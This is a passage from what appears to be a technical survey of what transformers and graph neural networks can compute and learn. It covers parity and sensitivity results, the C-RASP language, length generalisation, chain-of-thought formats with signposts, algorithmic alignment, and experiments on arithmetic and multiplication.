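Whether fewer layers could be enough depends, as with following pointers, on the conjecture about telling one ring from two on parallel machines with limited memory. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) describes an equivalent statement, that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory takes at least logarithmically many rounds on these machines. The conjecture would be hard to prove, because a proof that connectivity takes more than a fixed number of rounds would also place connectivity outside NC1. With a million inputs, a machine that holds 1,024 bits can compute ten levels of a circuit of two-input gates in one round, since a gate at that height depends on at most 1,024 inputs. Every problem in NC1 therefore takes only a fixed number of rounds.

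Sanford and colleagues compared trained networks on random graphs. The numbers are percentages of correct answers after training on 1,000 and on 100,000 graphs.

| Model | Connectivity | Shortest path | Number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.8 / 83.8 | 50.2 / 55.0 | 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Message-passing network with trainable messages | 94.0 / 94.4 | 66.8 / 72.6 | 99.4 / 99.8 |
| Transformer with 60 million parameters | 92.9 / 98.0 | 57.4 / 97.1 | 31.6 / 91.7 |

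With little data, the message-passing network with trainable messages did best of the three on every task, including counting a node's neighbours, which needs only local information. With more data, the transformer overtook it on both tasks that involve distant nodes. These results are consistent with the proofs but hardly test them, because the random graphs, as Sanford and colleagues note, contain very short cycles, unlike the long rings on which message passing must fail.

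## Proofs about what training finds

In most of the constructions so far, someone chose the weights by hand. Training has to find weights from examples and can fail even when good weights exist. Proofs about training are harder than proofs about expressivity, and most replace the usual training procedure with a simpler one.

### Why parity is hard to learn

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, measures how the error responds to a slight change in each weight and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. When the target is a parity, this measurement contains very little information. Suppose the answer *y* is the parity of some unknown subset of *n* bits, with +1 for even and −1 for odd. For one weight, let *g* be the rate at which the network's output *f* changes with that weight. The slope of the squared error is

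$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y(x)\,g(x)]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all strings. Only the last term depends on the target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. It follows that the square of 𝔼[*yg*], averaged over the 2ⁿ possible targets, is at most 𝔼[*g*²]/2ⁿ. For 30 bits, the part of the slope that depends on the target is typically no more than 1/32,768 of the size of *g*. Random error in a batch of examples hides a signal this weak unless the batch contains about a billion examples, which is as many as there are strings.

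If the subset has only three of the 30 bits, there are 4,060 candidates instead of a billion, and the same bound allows a signal of up to 1/64. Transformers learn such sparse parities well. The calculation holds for any network, but only for a subset chosen at random. It doesn't cover the parity of all the bits, which is one fixed function that the starting weights might happen to suit.

Hahn and Rofin found a reason specific to transformers. It depends on average sensitivity, the number of bits in a string whose flipping would change the answer, averaged over all strings. For three bits, the average sensitivity of parity is 3, because every flip changes the answer. For the function that returns the first bit, it is 1. For majority it is 1.5, because no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings. For 100 bits,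 the average sensitivity is 100 for parity, 1 for the first bit and about 8 for majority.

Hahn and Rofin take a transformer that outputs +1 or −1, shift all its weights by a random amount of total size ρ, and measure the mean squared change in its output, *S*. If the vectors are more than 12 times as long as the network is deep, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

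where *L* is the number of layers and *d* the length of the vectors. The last term is tiny for wide networks. For parity the ratio is 1, so any shift, however small, changes the output by 1 on average once the strings are long enough. A network that outputs 0 for every string, halfway between the two answers, has the same error. For majority the ratio falls towards zero as strings get longer, so the theorem sets no limit.

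This happens because soft attention averages its inputs. Flipping one bit in a million moves an average by about a millionth, and layer normalisation has to magnify that difference enough to change the answer. It divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so it magnifies strongly only if the entries are almost equal. A random shift in the weights makes them less equal, which removes most of the magnification.

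Hahn and Rofin averaged 39 successful training runs on 25-bit parity and found that the solution became much more fragile when the error fell to zero, as the theory predicts. They also labelled the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings with a random function and trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of them. On the remaining strings, the networks' answers followed a less sensitive function than the random function, and the sensitivity was lower when there were fewer training examples. The theorem applies to transformers without a mask and describes the error surface around a solution, not the course of training.

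A chain of thought removes this obstacle. If the network writes the running parity after every bit, each new token depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. Such solutions stayed robust at lengths of around 300. But the network still has to find the next bit in the input, and whether the method works on longer strings depends on this step.

### A language for computations that extend to longer inputs

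Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024. A C-RASP program computes values at every position of a string. It can check which letter is at the position, count the positions so far that have some property, add, subtract or compare counts, and combine true-or-false values with AND and NOT. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended C-RASP so that a program can also look back a fixed distance and test whether the position number fits a repeating pattern, such as being even.

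This program, adapted from theirs, checks whether a string contains *ab*:

```
after_a(i)  :=  count of positions j = i - 1 that hold a,  is at least 1
ab_ends(i)  :=  position i holds b  AND  after_a(i)
total(i)    :=  count of positions j up to i with ab_ends(j)
accept(i)   :=  total(i) is at least 1
```

On the string *baaba* it computes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
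| Letter | b | a | a | b | a |
| after_a | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| ab_ends | no | no | no | yes | no |
| total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The value at the last position is the answer. A count over all positions so far, as in the line for total, corresponds to an attention head that weights those positions equally and, at position *i*, outputs the count divided by *i*. All such counts at that position are divided by the same *i*, so the position-wise network can compare them without knowing *i*. A count that looks back a fixed distance, as in the line for after_a, corresponds to a head that focuses on the position at that distance.

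A C-RASP program can compute majority with a single comparison of counts. No program can compute parity, because C-RASP can compare counts but cannot find the remainder when a count is divided by two. A program can tell whether a string made up only of *a*s has even length, because it can get this from the position number, but it cannot tell whether the number of *a*s among other letters is even. Huang and colleagues also proved that no program can tell, for strings of *a*, *b* and *e*, whether the last letter other than *e* is a *b*, because that letter may be any distance back and counts don't depend on order.

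Yang and colleagues worked out exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program, and gave an algorithm that decides this for any given regular language. Its running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the language's states. The algorithm has to detect the difference between the two sets of strings described earlier, which transformers extended so differently. Let the height be the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s so far. In strings built from *ab* and *bbaa*, the current height and the number of times each letter has occurred at each height always determine which letters may follow. In strings built from *ab* and *aabb*, they do not. The beginnings *abaab* and *aabba* have the same height and the same counts, but only *b* may follow *abaab*, while either letter may follow *aabba*.

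### An idealised learner

Huang and colleagues proved that functions with C-RASP programs extend to longer inputs, for an imaginary learner that does the following for every length *n*:

1. It considers all transformers with a context window of *n* tokens, of any width, that use positions only through the distances between them.
2. It keeps those that give the right output for every input of up to *n*/2 tokens.
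3. Among these, it chooses one whose complexity is within 1/*n* of the lowest possible. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty on attention that depends on position alone.

If a C-RASP program computes the function, then once *n* is large enough, the chosen networks are right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens, twice the length of the training inputs. The program limits how complex the chosen networks can be, and only finitely many different algorithms fall within that limit. Every wrong one makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only right ones remain.

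Huang and colleagues again use two people to show that a function is outside the theorem's reach. Alice has the first half of the input and Bob the second. For functions that the theorem covers, a few counts summarise Alice's half, so she can tell Bob everything he needs in a number of bits proportional to log *n*. Five counts of up to 1,000, for example, take 50 bits. To copy 1,000 random bits, however, Bob needs all 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. A network can copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice, because after writing a symbol it can find the same symbol in the original and write the one that follows.

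Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The networks stayed accurate on longer strings for the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that don't. All of these tasks are in TC0, so one could not have predicted the difference from their circuit class. Huang and colleagues chose their training settings by performance on lengths of up to 100, so only the results for 101 to 150 tokens test lengths that played no part in that choice.

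### Chains of thought that extend to longer inputs

With hand-chosen weights, transformers that write chains of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which problems transformers can still solve if the chain must also generalize to longer inputs. They proved that a yes-or-no problem is in TC0 if a C-RASP program can write its chain of thought with a finite vocabulary, however long the chain is.

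Suppose the program has three counters and the input has 1,000 tokens. When the chain begins, the program can use only the counter values and the last few tokens of the input. These determine everything it writes afterwards, even if the chain runs for a trillion tokens. The counters have at most 1,001³ combinations of values, about a billion, so a threshold circuit can compute the counters and look up the final answer in a table of polynomial size. Filling in the table might take an enormous amount of computation, but the circuit only has to contain the finished table, because TC0 here is the version without the uniformity requirement.

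Kraus and colleagues extended the argument to every problem on which the idealised learner generalises to longer inputs. If a problem lies outside TC0, there is some rule for how much longer the test inputs are than the training inputs under which the learner fails at infinitely many training lengths. For permutation tracking, this conclusion is conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1. The proof covers networks with no position encodings or with a learned vector for each position. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with rotary encodings and ALiBi, two common relative encodings, because C-RASP can express transformers that use them.

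In the permutation-tracking chain described earlier, the network writes the order that results from move 7 and then has to find move 8 in the input. This is difficult because the distance back to move 8 depends on the length of the input, so looking back a fixed distance does not help. Counts give only the number of moves of each kind. If the same few moves repeat, the network cannot find the right one by its content either.

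### A parity chain that only counts

Parity is in TC0, so the theorem allows a chain for it, but the usual chain, with one running parity for every bit, has the same problem of finding the next bit. Kraus and colleagues give a C-RASP program that writes a token only when the parity changes. It starts with E for even, then alternates between O and E until the number of these tokens is one more than the number of ones in the input. For the input 1101, which has three ones, it works like this:

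| Ones in the input | E and O tokens so far | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | E |
| 3 | 1 | O |
| 3 | 2 | E |
| 3 | 3 | O |
| 3 | 4 | a separator |

After the separator, the program repeats the last token before it, O for odd, and stops. Each step compares two counts and looks back one or two places, without needing the positions of the ones.

### Signposts and records of change

Kraus and colleagues also proved that the limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the input. The idealised learner can then learn to simulate any Turing machine. Their construction adds signposts, which are numbered tokens that follow the input symbols. Every signpost in an input is different, so the network can find a place by matching its signpost, and copying no longer fails on repeated symbols. In 2026, Sarrof and colleagues introduced C*-RASP, which extends the language with such matching. A C*-RASP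 program can test whether two signposts are equal, or whether one is the next number after the other, but it has no separate rule for each signpost.

Matching finds all the earlier steps at which the machine visited a given tape cell, but not the most recent one, which holds the current symbol. If the records show that the machine wrote Y twice and W once, the cell might hold either, depending on the order. Kraus and colleagues therefore record each change with its old and new value. Suppose a cell starts blank and changes from blank to Y, from Y to W, and from W back to Y:

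| Symbol | At the start | Changes into it | Changes out of it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The balance is 1 for the symbol in the cell and 0 for every other, so counting is enough to identify the symbol in the cell. Each step of the machine takes four tokens: the machine's state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the record of the change. A machine that runs for 1,000 steps on an input of 100 symbols needs 4,000 tokens, plus at most 2,202 to write out the result. Jiang and colleagues had already proved that chains which extend to longer inputs can be Turing-complete, but their proof uses a special kind of position encoding, and its chains may be much longer.

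A real model has a finite vocabulary, but its context window is also finite. Kraus and colleagues point out that a window of *N* tokens needs only *N*/2 signposts. A window of 256,000 tokens therefore needs 128,000 signposts, more than twice a vocabulary of 50,000 ordinary tokens. Ordinary numbers can only partly replace signposts, because a model that spells out long numbers in digits again has a finite vocabulary.

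### Tests of the two formats

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters on parity, Boolean formula evaluation and permutation tracking. The training examples had lengths up to 30 or 50, and the test examples were up to twice as long. The compared networks differed only in the format of the input and chain.

| Task, training length 30 | Format | Result on longer inputs |
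|---|---|---|
| Parity | One running parity per bit | Failed |
| Parity | Changes only | Accurate up to length 60 |
| Formula evaluation | Signposts | Much better than without them |
| Permutation tracking | Signposts | Extended to about 51 moves |
| Permutation tracking | Signposts and changes | Better still |

At a training length of 50, permutation tracking worked much less well. Only one of the runs that combined both formats worked on longer inputs, and Kraus and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more than seven million training examples. In a simpler version with two kinds of object instead of five, they looked for the first mistake in each chain. Signposts greatly reduced copying mistakes. At longer lengths, most of the remaining mistakes were wrong updates, which stayed rare when the chain recorded changes.

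These tests favored the method in some ways. In three settings, Kraus and colleagues ran seven random starts for each format and reported the best three, chosen using validation data that included lengths beyond the training range. For permutation tracking, they also gave signposts seven times the normal weight in the training error. Because each training example started from a random position and a random signpost number, the networks had already seen all the positions and signposts in the longer tests, just not combined into inputs that long.

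They also tested the formats on existing models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the signposts were ordinary numbers. The tests used 100 problems at each length from 10 to 30, in steps of five. Signposts generally improved accuracy on formula evaluation and permutation tracking, especially at longer lengths. Without them, accuracy on long problems sometimes fell below random guessing because the models stopped following the instructions.

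In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any reasoning. Comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" improved all three models' answers. This is weaker evidence for the theory because the comments also repeat each new value and mark which lines overwrite an old one.

### What the idealised learner leaves out

Gradient descent does not train on every input up to a given length, and it is not guaranteed to find the simplest network that fits the data. Huang and colleagues describe extending their theorem to partial data and real training as an open problem. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long the training inputs must be for the learner to succeed.

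The transformer in the theorem multiplies its attention scores by log *n*, as in the proof by Jiang and colleagues, but working models do not. Ordinary training does not include the complexity penalty either, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard starting weights favour low values of the penalty's unusual position term.

The negative results have a gap too. A transformer trained on a function with no C-RASP program may still generalize to inputs twice the training length, because the proof shows failure only on test inputs that may be much longer. Many real tasks also have inputs of limited size.

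Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, shows why this last point matters. Wei uses the theorem of Kraus and colleagues to argue that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, transformers cannot learn to interpret nested sentences such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", which evaluates to true. Such sentences can encode any Boolean formula, so evaluating them at every depth is as hard as permutation tracking. Wei thinks this explains benchmark results in which transformers scored 40.6 per cent on unfamiliar sentence structures, against 70.8 per cent for systems with built-in grammar rules.

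But the benchmark nests sentences at most 12 levels deep, and Wei says ordinary language rarely goes beyond five. With two-part connectives, a sentence 12 levels deep has at most 4,096 basic statements. There are only finitely many such sentences, so small circuits of fixed depth can evaluate them all. The theorem applies to unlimited depth, so it cannot explain errors at depth 12.

### Graph networks that match the algorithm

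For graph networks, theorists have mostly asked how well a network's structure fits an algorithm for the task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this fit algorithmic alignment. The standard example is the Bellman–Ford method for shortest paths, which repeats the update

$$\text{dist}_k(u) = \min_{v}\big(\text{dist}_{k-1}(v) + \text{cost}(v,u)\big)$$

A message-passing network already collects information from each node's neighbours and repeats this in every layer, so its trainable parts only have to learn the update. A plain feedforward network that receives all the nodes at once has to learn the collection and repetition as well.

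Suppose a network has *n* trainable modules, and replacing each one with a suitable step of an algorithm makes the whole network carry out that algorithm. The network aligns with the task at *M* examples if *n* times the number of examples needed to learn the hardest step is at most *M*. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* proves that about *M* examples are then enough to learn the whole task. The proof assumes that the modules are trained one after another, with the correct intermediate answers as labels. When the task is to add up the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the bound on the number of examples is larger for a plain network than for a graph network by a factor proportional to ℓ², which is 625 for 25 objects if the constant is 1.

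Their experiments trained complete networks without intermediate labels. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, and all of these designs can in principle approximate the same functions, so differences in the test scores reflect what training found:

- When the task was to find the difference between the highest and lowest value in a set of objects, a plain network scored 9 per cent. A network that processes each object separately and adds up the results (Deep Sets) scored 96 per cent. The plain network was perfect if the objects came sorted by value, because the answer is then one subtraction.
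- To find the two objects furthest apart, a network has to compare pairs. Deep Sets scored 21 per cent and graph networks more than 90.
- In a game based on shortest paths with unknown costs, a graph network scored 94 per cent with four layers and 95 with seven. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised accuracy by 23 per cent for the four-layer network and by 0.2 per cent for Deep Sets.
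- Graph networks failed to tell whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero. A network designed to try every subset scored 98 per cent.

These results concern how many examples a network needs for test problems like those in training. Outside the training range, the output of a network whose units compute max(0, *z*) continues almost in a straight line, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width that train in very small steps, and networks of other sizes behaved the same way in experiments. If such a network learns *x*² for *x* between −2 and 2 and then continues with the slope it has at 2, its output at 10 is 36 instead of 100.

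A graph network can therefore extrapolate if its design already contains the nonlinear part of the algorithm, leaving its trainable parts only a linear function to learn. In the Bellman–Ford update, suppose a node has neighbours at distances 3 and 7, over edges with weights 5 and 2. The sums are 8 and 9, and the update takes the minimum, 8. If the network takes the minimum of its messages, it only has to learn addition, which stays correct for larger numbers. If it adds up its messages, it has to approximate the minimum with a curved function, which becomes inaccurate outside the training range. In the experiments, networks that took minima generalized to larger graphs and new edge weights, while those that added their messages did not.

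For shortest paths, this explanation is still a hypothesis, though experiments support it. The researchers proved it for a simpler task, finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has. A network that takes a maximum over the nodes learns to do this for all graphs, but only if the training graphs are varied enough. Rings do not work as training data, because every node in a ring has two neighbours. The choice of training graphs mattered for shortest paths too, and errors were larger when those graphs had very few or very many edges.

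### Larger graphs

Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, asked when a network trained on small graphs will work on large ones. They describe a node's surroundings by its *d*-pattern, the information that *d* rounds of message passing can gather about them, much like a colour in the WL test. They found that networks have difficulty with larger graphs whose patterns differ from those in the training graphs. A node's state after *d* layers depends only on its *d*-pattern, so training constrains the network only on the patterns in the training graphs. Two sets of weights can therefore fit the small graphs equally well and give different answers on the large ones.

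Whether the patterns change as graphs grow depends on the kind of graph. A grid of 5 × 5 nodes contains every pattern that a two-layer network can encounter in any larger grid. In a random graph where a coin flip decides each edge, however, a node has about ten neighbours if the graph has 20 nodes and about 500 if it has 1,000, so training on the small graphs includes no nodes like those in the large one. If the network sums the states of each node's neighbours, the sums in the large graph fall far outside the training range, and its answers there are likely to be right only if the function it has to learn is also linear beyond that range.

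## Experiments on small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

Researchers test these predictions by training small transformers from random weights until they answer correctly on short inputs, then trying them on longer ones. They change one thing at a time, such as the position encoding, text format, number of layers or amount of training data, to find out which of these matter.

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare because researchers measure success differently. Some report the share of output symbols that are correct, while others count an answer as correct only if every symbol is. A network that gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets a whole 100-digit answer right only 37 per cent of the time. Some researchers report the best result from many random starts, which shows whether training can find a solution, while an average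 over several starts shows how reliably it does so.

### Fifteen tasks

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran the first large study of this kind in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*. They trained 20,910 networks across 15 tasks on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts tasks by the memory a machine needs to solve them when it reads its input one symbol at a time. Parity needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, from which the machine can take only the top item. Copying a string needs a tape the machine can read and write anywhere.

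The experiments compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a fixed-length vector. Some of these recurrent networks also had a stack or a tape. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols on the longer strings, for the best of ten random starts.

| Task | Memory needed | Recurrent | With stack | With tape | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
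| Parity | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 50 |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 20 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 | 50 |
| Copying a string twice | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 | 50 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 50 |
| Sorting symbols of five kinds | Tape | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 | 20 |

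The Chomsky hierarchy predicted the recurrent networks' results fairly well. For example, the network with a stack learned to reverse a string by pushing every symbol and then popping them all. The hierarchy did not predict the transformers' results. They sorted symbols well but failed at parity, which needs much less memory. C-RASP accounts for both results, because sorting symbols of five kinds takes only five counts and some comparisons, whereas no C-RASP program computes parity.

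Delétang and colleagues tried five position encodings for the transformers, counting no encoding as one of the five, and the table shows the best results. They suspected that the encodings caused most of the failures, because longer strings contain position values that did not occur in training. The vectors after the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150.

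### Which regular languages extend to longer strings

Yang and colleagues tested the C-RASP prediction on 125 regular languages. After each letter, the network had to predict the state of a finite automaton that recognises the language. The training set had 10,000 strings of up to 50 letters, and the test strings had up to 500. The networks had no position encodings. A separator token followed each letter, and the network made predictions only at the separators, so it could not use direct access to the current letter as a shortcut.

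Yang and colleagues tested 54 combinations of layers, heads, vector length and learning rate on each language, and more if none of these fitted the short strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts, stopping once five of them were perfect on short strings. Accuracy stayed close to perfect far beyond 50 letters for languages with a C-RASP program, but usually collapsed soon after 50 for the others. The same split appeared in a second set of 50 languages with deeper nesting, with training strings of up to 200 letters and test strings of up to 500.

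Among the settings that were perfect on short strings, the researchers chose the one that did best on the longest test strings. The successes therefore show that training can find a solution that works on longer strings, but not that it would do so for someone who could not use long strings to choose the setting. The failures are stronger evidence, because they occurred with every setting in the search. Averages over the five starts showed the same split between successes and failures.

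An earlier study by Li and Cotterell suggested that transformers generalize only on a narrower class of languages. According to Yang and colleagues, that study included just three languages that have C-RASP programs but lie outside the class. It also required networks to accept or reject whole strings instead of tracking states.

### Numbering the digits

Position encodings matter a great deal for arithmetic, because a network adding two long numbers has to bring together the digits that belong in the same column. Researchers usually write the numbers with the last digit first, so that carries move in the direction of reading, and 458+327=785 becomes 854+723=587. Matching digits are four places apart when the numbers have three digits and 101 places apart when they have 100, a distance that never occurs in training on short numbers.

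McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, solved this by restarting the numbering at every number. They call the resulting vectors Abacus embeddings:

| Token | 8 | 5 | 4 | + | 7 | 2 | 3 | = | 5 | 8 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

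Digits in the same column now carry the same label, however long the numbers are. During training, the labels start at a random value between 1 and 100. A 20-digit number can have labels as high as 119, so training covers every label that a 100-digit sum requires.

After one day of training on a single graphics processor, with numbers of up to 20 digits, the best networks got up to 99 per cent of 100-digit sums exactly right. The previous record was 2.5 times the training length, and it relied on index hints, which are letters written into the text to label the columns, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. Kraus and colleagues developed their signposts from this idea. Index hints double the length of the answer, and their success depended heavily on the random start, with one network almost perfect at 100 digits and another getting nothing right at 90.

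Abacus embeddings help with the kind of alignment they encode, but not with others. McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 69 per cent of lists correctly, against 55 per cent with FIRE, a strong general-purpose encoding. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, networks with Abacus embeddings sorted 10 per cent correctly, against 21 per cent with FIRE. When both grew, no encoding exceeded 5 per cent.

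### Copying with small changes

A scratchpad is a chain of thought in a fixed format that the network learns from worked examples. Several studies had found that scratchpads alone did little for longer inputs. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, designed a format in which every line is a copy of the line before with a few small changes, like successive states of a Turing machine's tape. In this example, which adds 358 and 67, a letter marks the digit that the program is working on (a for 0, b for 1, up to j for 9), and ^ means that no digit is left:

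| Line | What happens |
|---|---|
| 358+67 | The problem |
| 35i+6h (1,5) | 8 + 7 = 15: carry 1, result so far 5 |
| 3f+g (1,25) | 5 + 6 + 1 = 12: carry 1, result so far 25 |
| d+^ (0,425) | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4: no carry, result so far 425 |
| 425 | The answer |

Copying is the main difficulty in this format, so Hou and colleagues used Hard-ALiBi, a position encoding that suits copying. Some heads can attend only to a short window of the most recent tokens, at most six in the addition experiments. The other heads attend to everything and have no position information. The restricted heads pick up the last few tokens, and an unrestricted head can then find where the same tokens occurred earlier and copy the token that followed.

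A transformer with 12 layers and 150 million parameters, trained with a scratchpad on sums of up to 50 digits, got 98 per cent of 100-digit sums right. The same method was 97 per cent accurate at multiplying a 100-digit number by a number of one or three digits. On a simple form of gradient descent, it was 95 per cent accurate with 80 data points after training on 50. Networks that had to answer without a scratchpad did much worse on longer inputs.

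In this format, a 100-digit sum takes roughly 16,000 tokens, because the program rewrites the remaining digits 100 times. The supporting proof assumes that no sequence of tokens of a certain length occurs twice, because a repeat would make it unclear which occurrence the network should copy. The experiments used random digits, which rarely contain long repeats, but a number such as 5,000,000,000,000 does. The multiplication experiments lengthened only one of the two numbers.

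Hou and colleagues also generated ten random Turing machines and trained a network on each. The networks predicted the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but they did not have to run the machines for many steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, a network would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

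### Why four-digit multiplication fails

Multiplication is the clearest case of a task that transformers can express but do not learn through ordinary training. It lies in TC0, because a circuit can multiply all pairs of digits at once and then add the shifted rows with majority gates, so the TC0 bound does not rule it out. Experiments have also produced networks that multiply numbers of a fixed short length in a single pass, which shows that transformers can do the task at those lengths.

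To multiply 8,331 by 5,015, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that *a*₀ = 1 and *b*₀ = 5. The digit of the answer in place *k* depends on the products *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k* and on the carry from the place before:

| Place | Products | Sum | With carry | Digit | Next carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1×1, 3×5 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
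| 2 | 1×0, 3×1, 3×5 | 18 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5, 3×0, 3×1, 8×5 | 48 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5, 3×0, 8×1 | 23 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5, 8×0 | 15 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom, the digits give 41,779,965. The digit in place 3 depends on all eight digits of the two factors.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on 80,800 multiplication problems, written with the last digit first. It got 81 per cent of the digits right but only about 1 per cent of the full answers. They also tracked the loss for each digit during training. Counting the last digit as place 0, the model learned places 0, 1 and 7 quickly and place 2 later, but never learned places 3 to 6. Late in training, the loss gradient came only from these middle digits, but gradient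 descent did not reduce their loss any further.

The arithmetic may explain why the middle digits give so little guidance. A network that already has the carry into place 3 and three of the four products still doesn't know the last digit of the missing product, which can be anything from 0 to 9. Its best guess is 0, which is right about one time in four. The network therefore gains little until it combines all four products, much as a network that has combined all but one of the bits in a parity still has to guess.

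The same small network learned the task under a different training method, implicit chain of thought. At first, every training example included the full working, such as 48 + 360 (408) for 12 × 34. After each pass through the data, the experimenters deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The final network got 100 per cent right without writing out any working. Since the architecture was the same, limited expressivity cannot explain why ordinary training failed.

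To find out how the successful network worked, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. The middle output digits responded to all the input digits they depend on in the successful network, but only to some of them in the failed one. The successful network's attention patterns showed that each first-layer head attended to one pair of digits and stored their product at an earlier token. Second-layer heads then collected the stored products needed for each output digit. The successful network also arranged its representations of the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits at one end and the odd digits at the other. The failed network's digits had no visible arrangement.

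These findings suggested a simpler repair. The running sum in the table's "with carry" column contains everything needed to compute the current digit and the next carry. Bai and colleagues attached a small extra output to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict this sum. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent, without any written working in the training data. The method works only if the experimenter knows in advance which intermediate quantity matters, and Bai and colleagues present it as an example, not a general cure. They tested only four-digit numbers, so their results do not show whether the learned method extends to longer ones.

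### Multiplication at any length

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a 321-parameter network to multiply binary numbers of two to six bits. The network then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without a mistake, in samples of 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths. It is a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell repeatedly updates its value using only the cells next to it.

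The input is a grid that already contains the product of every pair of bits. At each step, values outside the left column move one row down and one column to the left. Each cell in the left column keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, the left column changes as follows:

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
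| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 1 + 8 = 9. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of bits, and a 4,096-bit multiplication took 4,106 steps.

Wei concludes that multiplication does not really depend on distant digits and that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line and processing them in a fixed number of layers. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the setup gives the network most of the algorithm in advance: the grid, an extra input that shows whether each cell is odd or even, and the correct next state for every training example. The network only has to learn a local rule, which took 15 seconds. Multiplication also still depends on distant digits, since a carry needs one step for every place it moves.

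Small transformers and a recurrent network called Mamba learned the single step perfectly from the same grids, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to softmax, which spreads attention differently when there are more cells. The cellular automaton applies the same rule to the same small neighbourhood regardless of grid size.

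### More layers, more parameters, more data

Several of these experiments changed the size of the network or the training set and kept the task the same:

| Experiment | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, four-digit multiplication | From 2 layers and 4 heads to 12 layers and 8 heads | About 1 per cent correct in both cases |
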